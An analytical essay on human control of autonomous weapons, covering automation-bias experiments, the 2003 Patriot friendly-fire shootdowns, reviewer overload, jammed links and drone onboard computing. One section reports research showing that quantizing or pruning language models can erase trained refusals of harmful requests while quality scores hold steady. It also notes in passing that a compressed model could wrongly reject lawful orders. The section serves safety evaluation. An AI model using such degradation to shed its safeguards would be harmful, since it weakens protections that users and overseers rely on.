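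*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the United States delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation argued that people can also exercise judgement through automation, and it did not conclude that such weapons are unacceptable. Firlej and Taeihagh call the power to override a machine's decision direct control, and the trust that people can place in its performance indirect control. As they describe the American view, careful design and testing can provide some of the human judgement that a hurried operator cannot.

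Boardman and McNeish also accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible, because the enemy has cut communications, the response must be faster than a person can manage, or there are more machines than people can watch. Commanders can then exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and how the system acts, programming its responses to particular situations, and setting the conditions under which it aborts or disables itself. This fits a NATO research group's working description of human control, which requires "informed choices in sufficient time" to cause a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, but does not require those choices to be made during the attack.

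Critics who accept this can still ask how informed the early choice was. An earlier NATO team listed six conditions for human control: freedom to choose, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A commander who sets limits the evening before has plenty of time and freedom, but is weakest on understanding the situation, because it does not exist yet.

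How well preset limits work as human control depends on where the weapon is used. A captain who lets a gun fire by itself for the next hour at objects within 5 kilometres of the ship and faster than 600 metres per second knows a good deal about what it could hit, because hardly anything other than an incoming weapon moves that fast over open sea. These limits are a better form of control than a three-second veto because the captain has time to think about them. A commander who lets a drone attack any carrier in a square kilometre of farmland knows much less, and cannot tell from the limits who will be in the farmyard.

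Annett and Giordano would require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging targets. They admit that this causes delay but defend it because they think only human reasoning can assess proportionality. Their argument is convincing for the drone, because a 30-second approach leaves time for six seconds of thought, and a good interface can make the view clearer. For the gun, requiring approval would mean either losing the ship or treating the operator's reflex as an evaluation.

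If the delays in a human override add up to less than the time before harm, with some margin for jamming and for several alerts at once, it is a real safeguard and designers should keep it. Otherwise, they should not count it as a safeguard, and reviewers should judge the weapon on its limits alone.

Limits also go out of date. If somebody enters or leaves the farmyard at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that the scene has changed t minutes after the commander last saw it is 1 − e^(−t/20). That is about 10 per cent after 2 minutes and 78 per cent after a half-hour search. A commander who wants a current picture of the yard without relying on an override could therefore allow only a couple of minutes between the last human look and the strike.

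## How well people catch machine errors

Even with plenty of time to abort a strike, an operator must first notice that something is wrong. If the drone's software labels a tractor as an armoured personnel carrier and the operator believes it, the operator won't abort. The share of machine errors that people catch therefore limits how well human review can work.

Automation bias lowers that share. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to question it. An operator can approve the strike on the tractor even though the video clearly shows its large rear wheels, which psychologists call an error of commission. The operator can also overlook a child in the yard because the software has not marked one, which is an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better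 than their own judgement.

People who only supervise a machine can also lose track of what is happening around it. An operator flying a drone by hand has to keep looking at the ground, but one who only approves the software's labels can go for days without needing to. Making the software more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. If it gets 1 label in 1,000 wrong and the operator reviews 100 a day, an error turns up about every ten days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

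### Trust and well-placed trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, and it is well placed if it matches how often the machine is right. Suppose an operator and a machine each label a vehicle as military or civilian. The operator is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

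m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

An operator who is right 70 per cent of the time may believe that the machine is right 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the operator will put the chance that the machine is right at 63 per cent and defer to it. If the machine is actually guessing, that chance is only 30 per cent, and deferring usually replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The operator reasons the same way in both cases, but in the second has a false belief about the machine's accuracy. Surveys of how much soldiers trust a system are therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know its error rate.

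These are averages, and the operator may have better evidence in a particular case. If the operator can plainly see the tractor's wheels, they should overrule the label, even if the machine is usually more accurate.

### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave volunteers advice from a robot that agreed or disagreed with them at random. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. Once the robot had responded, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

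| | University volunteers (135) | Online volunteers (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The falls of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, the robot agreed and almost everyone kept their answer, so the loss over all rounds was roughly 9 and 12 points. That is still a large loss, given that the robot's advice contained no information.

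Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random, and they never learned whether they had been right. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but the online volunteers still rated its ability at the task above their own (3.8 out of 5 versus 2.9). Given that belief, it made sense to defer to the robot, especially for people who were unsure. Those who changed their answers had initially been about 17 points less confident than those who did not. A squad may be in a similar position, since it often does not find out who was in the building it hit.

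The robot's appearance made little difference. Online volunteers changed their answers in 68 to 69 per cent of disagreements with the two talking versions and in 65 per cent of those with a text-only machine.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually got advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

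With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the measure counts every change, including those from wrong to right, so it shows reliance rather than error. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the top of the scale also rests on few people.

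For their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

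Even these figures include rounds in which the bad advice changed nothing because the participant had already made the same mistake. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the untimed practice rounds (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), wrong advice overturned roughly one in ten of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the civilians'. This estimate is rough because the real rounds were harder than practice.

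Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. Their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

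### What volunteers can show about soldiers

Experiments with civilian volunteers can show that a tendency exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often a trained soldier will make the same mistake. A drone operator knows the equipment, has seen real vehicles from the air and has to answer for a bad strike, but may also be exhausted and under fire. Holbrook's task was not very stressful and, as the researchers acknowledge, did not resemble military targeting. They suspect that stress would increase trust in machines but did not test this.

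The cadets' results suggest that civilian error rates may overstate how often soldiers would err, though cadets are not experienced operators. Training is one possible reason for the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but it could not separate the effect of training from whatever else distinguishes people who choose West Point.

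Military students are open to persuasion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving all the civilians would lead to six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would lead to four million. The adviser recommended sacrificing all the civilians to keep total deaths lowest, and 30 cadets moved towards that option. When the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

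The robot swayed 20 of 41 cadets and the human swayed 10 of 21, so they were about equally persuasive. This dilemma has no agreed answer, so the study measured influence rather than the ability to catch errors. It also had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Trained crews failed to catch machine errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the sky. On the night of 22 March, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, after the computers misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after its computers misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

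The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, whose findings make it possible to separate the causes of the accident.

| Cause | What went wrong | What the crew could do in about a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them | Doubt the label, if they knew of the weakness |
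| Identification signals | The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second signal | Nothing |
| Information and display | A symbol showed a missile heading for the battery, whose own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States | Ask headquarters through a neighbouring battery |
| Training | The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Nothing |
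| Operator decision | The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed | Wait |

The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed the crew if the object had been a real missile. The display also gave them little information to judge by, since Patriot shows its computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

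*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced both shootdowns to decisions made years before. Hawley, who studied the cases for the Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had already exposed Patriot's classification errors, but that this information was never added to crew training. As the Army added automation, crews gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted of what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

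Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley concluded that these conditions produced automation bias, though he warned against blaming the operators too much. His warning seems right for the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it had almost no evidence against the machine's label. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but better information would have helped more.

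The errors were rare per sortie but made up 18 per cent of US Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or roughly 20,000 for each friendly aircraft Patriot shot down. But there were only nine ballistic missiles to engage, so 2 of the 11 US engagements hit friendly aircraft. The crews were following a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, with many friendly aircraft overhead. The board recommended giving operators more control.

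### Mistakes people make without AI

People misidentify targets without AI too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sources might have helped, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

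People can also reject correct machine output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the airliner down.

The question is therefore how soldiers do with AI compared with soldiers without it, and not whether people with AI ever make mistakes. Let m again be the share of the machine's labels that are right. If a reviewer catches a share k of its errors and wrongly rejects a share r of its correct labels, their combined accuracy is

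m(1 − r) + k(1 − m).

If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of its errors but rejects 5 per cent of its correct labels, together they are right 89.5 per cent of the time. That is better than a person who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone, but slightly worse than the machine alone. The reviewer improves accuracy only if k(1 − m) > rm, where m is the machine's accuracy, k is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of its correct labels that the reviewer rejects. In this example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors.

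If the machine proposes 1,000 strikes, this reviewer stops 40 mistaken ones and 45 lawful ones, which raises the total number of errors by five. A commander could still reasonably keep the reviewer, because a mistaken strike does more harm than a missed one.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* similarly says that human-AI teams are unlikely to outperform people or AI alone unless the people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. The experiments above show that bad advice makes people perform worse, but none compared soldiers using a realistic targeting system with soldiers doing the same task unaided. They therefore don't show whether a good system with a human reviewer would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do now.

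### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how much time the reviewer has. If a brigade's software proposes 60 targets an hour and three reviewers spend four minutes on each one, they can handle 45 an hour, so the queue grows by 15 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 120 proposals would be waiting, and a new one would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes.

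To keep up with λ proposals an hour, c reviewers can spend at most 60c/λ minutes on each, which is three minutes here. If an update doubles the flow to 120 an hour, they have 90 seconds. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and, using invented catch rates, that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in four minutes but only 50 per cent in 90 seconds. With enough staff to spend four minutes on each of 60 proposals, the brigade would approve 0.6 wrong targets an hour. At 120 an hour and 90 seconds each, it would approve three, five times as many, because twice as many proposals would be wrong and reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

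Queues also form before reviewers reach their limit, because proposals arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, the average wait is

tρ / (1 − ρ),

where t is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, the wait is 8 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time and 38 minutes for one who is busy 95 per cent of the time. In the farmyard example, the chance that the scene has changed during the wait would rise from 33 to 85 per cent.

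Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or about one every 50 seconds, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets, but the article raises the question of when validation becomes a fiction because exhausted analysts "rubber-stamp" whatever the software recommends.

Whether reviewers have enough time depends on how quickly proposals arrive at busy times, as well as on the weekly total. At two minutes each, 12,000 reviews a week take 400 hours, which three people on duty around the clock could manage. At five minutes each, the work would take six people. That is not many for a national army, and some of the 12,000 assets may be repeat sightings or things nobody plans to attack. But attacks come in bursts. If the software produced 300 proposals an hour during an offensive, six reviewers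 splitting the work would have 72 seconds for each proposal.

The article doesn't say how many reviewers there are, how long they spend or how many errors they miss. It does say that front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength and that one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Rubber-stamping in Ukraine is therefore plausible but unmeasured. The article says observers have already seen it in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the real issue was the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, which, if true, means adding reviewers would not have fixed the problem.

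Armies may be tempted to use AI to cut staff as well as time. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system and 20 people, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 people could have noticed a mistake. When reviewers are overloaded, letting unreviewed proposals expire or making the software propose fewer targets is safer than shortening every review.

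### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An explanation helps if the operator can check it. If the software outlines what it has identified as a gun turret, the operator can see that the outline surrounds a tractor's exhaust pipe. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

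The aircraft test shows that a reassuring description can increase reliance without any gain in accuracy. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. In both cases, the advice was right only by chance. The cadets were sensible to take testing into account, but a supplier's false claim would have had the same effect. In Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed became 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

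Displays of uncertainty might direct attention to the doubtful cases. The evidence is weak, because these experiments tested general statements about the adviser, not a certainty score for each target. The young civilians in the aircraft test hardly reacted to the description of testing, changing 11.7 per cent of their answers with the well-tested adviser and 11.4 per cent with the other. Holbrook's robot warned everyone that it was fallible, and most people still deferred to it, but there was no unwarned group to show whether the warning helped. A score for each target would also have to be correct where the drone is flying, or it would mislead in the same way as the village classifier.

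Forced delays have some support from outside the military. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced their overreliance on AI. They suggest making people deliberate before seeing the advice, but did not test this for decisions to kill. Committing to an answer first is not enough, because participants in both the robot and aircraft experiments did so and many still switched. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if reviewers receive 300 proposals an hour, an extra 30 seconds on each adds two and a half hours of work every hour.

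A second reviewer who relies on the same information as the first will tend to miss the same errors, just as an onboard monitor does when it shares the main system's sensors. Ramos had several sources, and all of them gave the wrong location. A second Patriot operator at the same screen might not have recognised the Tornado either, but someone at headquarters with a wider view of the air traffic might have. None of these studies tested a second reviewer, and assigning one to every target doubles the workload.

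Training can make people more or less careful about machine errors. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the machine, while West Point's teaching may have made its cadets more careful. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, called for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". Instructors could, for example, insert a friendly aircraft that the software labels as a missile. Such training is a sensible response to errors too rare for people to learn from, but the experiments described here did not test it.

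Planted errors would also let a commander measure the catch rate. If instructors plant 100 errors in a unit's simulated targets and the operators catch 80, the true rate is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. The unit could repeat the test with half the review time, at the end of a night shift or after a software update. It could also include correct labels to see how many lawful targets the operators wrongly reject. Giving the same scenes to operators without the software would provide the comparison with unaided soldiers that the published experiments lack.

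## Jammed links, limited computing power and unreliable sensors

If the software mistakes a tractor for a personnel carrier, an operator who notices the error still needs a working radio to call off the strike, and at the tactical edge the enemy often jams the signal. An onboard monitor can act without the radio, but it depends on a small computer and on a camera that smoke or mud can block.

### Why the link fails during the final dive

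A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the drone is listening to. In open air, the noise and the operator's signal both weaken with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²,

where P_j and P_s are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the drone. Suppose the carrier beside the farmhouse, two kilometres from the squad, has a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter. Halfway there, noise and signal are equally strong. When the drone is 100 metres from the carrier, the noise is (1,900/100)² = 361 times as strong as the signal. The operator's commands are therefore least likely to get through at the end of the dive, when an abort is the last safeguard left.

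Links can also fail at this stage without jamming. The Hornet is a strike drone controlled through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make its antenna lose the satellite, UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports.

An abort command has one advantage, which is that it is very short. Information theory sets an upper limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry data:

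C = B log₂(1 + S/J),

where B is the width of the frequency band. With a band of 2 megahertz and noise 361 times as strong as the signal, the limit is about 8,000 bits per second. A command of 32 bytes, or 256 bits, would take 0.03 seconds. A jammer 100 times as powerful would cut the limit to 80 bits per second and stretch the command to 3.2 seconds. Real radios do worse than this, but designers can still give the abort command its own slow, robust channel, so that it can get through when video cannot.

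### Sending a picture for human review

The operator also has to see what the drone sees. The table uses assumed values of 300 kilobytes for a compressed image, 10 kilobytes for a crop showing only the vehicle, and 2 megabits per second needed for video. The three data rates for a good link, a degraded one and a heavily jammed one are also assumptions.

| Sent to the operator | 5 megabits/s | 250 kilobits/s | 10 kilobits/s |
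|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the vehicle | 0.02 s | 0.3 s | 8 s |
| Full image | 0.5 s | 9.6 s | 4 min |
| Ten seconds of video | Live | 80 s | 33 min |

In the earlier example of the boy who runs into the yard, the operator had 18 seconds to spare. One full image would take more than half of that time to arrive over the degraded link. Meanwhile, the drone would fly 288 metres and the boy could run almost 50, so the image would be out of date. Over the heavily jammed link, the image would arrive long after the strike.

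If the image travels in 250 packets and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, it will almost never arrive complete at the first attempt. Resending the missing packets adds only about 11 per cent to the data sent, but the request for them has to reach the drone, and it travels in the direction that the jammer on the carrier disrupts most. Packet loss damages video more than single images because most video formats save data by sending only the changes between frames. One lost packet can then spoil every frame until the next complete one, a common reason for a picture like the squad's to freeze.

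The software selects which part of the image to send. A crop of the carrier takes a third of a second over the degraded link, but it leaves out the farmhouse and the boy, so the operator can confirm that the vehicle is a carrier without learning who is near it. It would be better to use the next second to send a coarse image of the whole yard as well.

### Drones that attacked without a link

In Ukraine, drones routinely finish an attack after jamming has cut them off from their operators. The operator marks a target in the video, and the drone's software then tracks it and steers the drone to it. Zhluktenko described this as very useful, and said a human was still largely in control of every system now on the battlefield. Such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because a person has picked the target.

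On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), this was a deliberate one-off test in which the drones had no connection to an operator and attacked whatever they found. Jamming had not cut the link. Human pilots later inspected the area with drones and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

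The claim comes from one man, who supplies drone technology and may benefit from the publicity. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since it officially says it does not field such weapons.

The other report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), in the New York Times, concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. It relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and that near it the software had chosen its own target, most likely propane tanks. The drones had cameras and an Nvidia minicomputer but no antennas. Investigators said they had read code on the minicomputer that listed the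 kinds of object it was trained to attack.

Reporters saw debris from two other drones and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. But as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times report.

| Claim | Who made it | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
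| Ukrainian drones with no link killed soldiers in 2024 | Kokhanovskyy | None reported |
| Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia carried a Jetson Orin | Ukrainian officials | Yes, for two drones, by reporters and Nvidia |
| The drone that killed three people chose its own target | Ukrainian officials and experts | None reported |
| Dozens of such drones now appear near Zaporizhzhia every day | Serhiy Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* | None reported |

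A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have radioed an abort, but weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates does not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence of that, but so far only the Ukrainian side has described it. The account is still plausible, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

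If the account is right, the drone failed to steer past a building, hit a wall and exploded near the three people. It had not mistaken them for a target, so recognition software that could tell civilians from soldiers might not have saved anyone. The people who sent the drone to a petrol station in a city had already put civilians at risk.

### Fitting the safeguards on one small computer

The computer in those drones is a consumer product. One version costs $249, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. NVIDIA lists the Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 gigabytes of memory and 67 trillion operations per second, and the larger AGX Orin with 64 gigabytes and 275 trillion. It lists its newest series, Jetson Thor, with up to 128 gigabytes and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. The power figures for the two Orin boards come from *NVIDIA Jetson Deep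 Dive* (2026), a guide by the vendor RDP.

The last column assumes a drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that use 200 watts, so it could fly for 30 minutes without an onboard computer.

| Computer | Memory | Power | Flight time with the computer at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 7–25 W | 27 min |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | 15–60 W | 23 min |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 40–130 W | 18 min |

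The estimates leave out the computer's own weight, which would shorten the flights further. A small drone designed to blow itself up will usually get the cheapest board that can do the job.

On that board, the safeguards have to share memory with everything else. Suppose the operating system, flight software, perception, prediction, monitor and log need 4.5 of the 8 gigabytes. The designers also want a language model to read the commander's orders in plain English. The model has three billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would need 6 gigabytes, more than the 3.5 left. Compressing it to 4.5 bits per parameter reduces that to 1.7 gigabytes, so it fits.

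Processing time is limited too. If the drone analyses ten images a second, it has 100 milliseconds for each. It might divide that time as follows (the figures are invented but reasonable).

| Task | At full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Safety monitor | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Logging and preparing video | 15 ms | 30 ms |
| Left for predicting consequences | 30 ms | None (40 ms short) |

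If each simulated future takes 3 milliseconds, the drone can compare ten of them with its processor at full speed. If the processor overheats or switches to a low-power mode and runs at half speed, it cannot finish its other tasks in time even without the simulations, so it has to drop at least one of those tasks.

Logging is the easiest thing to cut, because the drone flies just as well without it, but then nobody can reconstruct a bad strike. A smaller perception network would save more time but would probably miss more people. Analysing five images a second instead of ten would leave time to simulate ten futures again, but a drone diving at 30 metres per second would then travel 6 metres between images instead of 3. The monitor takes too little time to be worth cutting. It is safest on a separate small chip with its own power supply, where an overloaded main computer cannot delay it.

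### What compression does to trained refusals

Developers usually compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight (a number the model learned in training) less precisely. In a 4-bit version, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Another method, pruning, removes some weights. Developers normally check that the compressed model still performs its task well, but a model can pass that check after losing much of its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

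The clearest evidence comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared 51 versions of six language models. In nine of the compressed versions, output quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 8 points higher on a standard measure of text quality and 68 points lower on refusals. Seven of the nine were compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The models had at most about seven billion parameters. Other AI models judged the answers, but a second judge reclassified none of the nine.

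Compression can make a model either more or less compliant. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models. When the test forced the model to start with the opening words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. On 400 prompts written to trick the model, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

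The Llama result is not clearly an improvement, because the compressed model also refused more harmless requests that were worded like tricks. In military use, such a model could reject lawful orders because of their wording. Llama 3.2 3B had also done badly on legal compliance in *WARBENCH*, so compression had little room to make it worse.

Kaya then made random changes to the weights, as large as those from quantization. These shifted the models' behaviour by close to zero on average, so the shifts seen after quantization came from its particular rounding errors. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not change the behaviour of either of the two models that had shifted. Kadadekar's refusal rates also changed by less than 3 points in that format, though one of its six versions still failed the wider safety checks. An engineer therefore cannot predict the effect from the number of bits and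 has to test the exact file that will run on the drone.

The test also has to include many prompts. Kaya's 8-bit versions showed no net shift, yet 3 to 10 per cent of individual answers changed category when the test forced the opening words. In the Llama test, 54 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way. Someone who tried only ten prompts could easily have seen no change, or a change in the wrong direction.

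Other studies broadly agree. Kharinaev and colleagues' 2025 audit of 66 quantized model versions, which Kaya summarises, found no method that was consistently safest. Pruning seems to damage safety more suddenly than quantization does. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp change in refusals between 30 and 50 per cent of weights removed, while 4-bit quantization preserved them better. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes the same contrast, but also gives an example of a small model that, after 4-bit quantization alone, wrote a phishing message the original had refused to write.

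*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that shortening a model's input to save memory can systematically weaken its refusals. A drone that condensed 20 pages of rules of engagement into a short internal summary might therefore behave differently from one that used the full text.

All this evidence comes from text and image-reading chat models, so it does not show how compression affects a weapon's recognition software. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization changed 5 to 13.6 per cent of a language model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. If recognition software behaved similarly, a compressed detector could keep its average score while getting better at spotting carriers and worse at spotting children.

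### When the camera sees less

Published figures on recognition in the field mostly give range. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Automatic target recognition used to work at 300 metres. It now works at about one kilometre in combat, roughly half the maximum of two kilometres in ideal conditions. If a drone dives at 30 metres per second, recognition at one kilometre gives the operator about 33 seconds of warning. If smoke cut the range to 300 metres, the operator would have 10 seconds, less than the 12 the abort took in the earlier example.

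These ranges apply to targets that include tanks and other vehicles, and people are much smaller. With a camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers 0.6 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a seven-metre carrier spans about 12 pixels and a person less than one. If the software needs 10 pixels across a person's body, it can recognise a person only within about 83 metres. The drone needs 60 metres to pull out of its dive, which leaves less than a second to react. A lens with four times the magnification would extend the recognition range to about 330 metres, but it would show only a quarter of the width at a time, so it might show the carrier but not the yard.

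Bad conditions can also make a protective rule more permissive. Suppose the drone may strike if it detects nobody near the target, and people are in the yard 30 per cent of the time. In clear air, the software detects them in 95 per cent of those cases, so when it reports an empty yard there is about a 2 per cent chance that somebody is there. If smoke cuts detection to 60 per cent, that chance rises to about 15 per cent. If mud covered the camera, the software would report an empty yard every time. A safer rule would require the drone to confirm that it could have seen a person, for example by measuring contrast in the image, and would treat any area it cannot see as occupied.

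Thermal cameras can see people through some kinds of smoke, but not through the wall of a farmhouse, and a person is hard to pick out when the ground is as warm as a body. Damage can be harder to notice than weather. A hard landing that knocks the camera one degree out of line shifts its aim by about 5 metres at 300 metres without blurring the image.

Unfamiliar surroundings affect navigation as well as recognition. The drones found in Zaporizhzhia compared the ground below with stored images to stay on course. Snow or a week of shelling can change how the ground looks, and the monitor that keeps a drone inside its area would then rely on a wrong position. New surroundings also change the mix of soldiers and civilians in view, and therefore the share of targets who are civilians.

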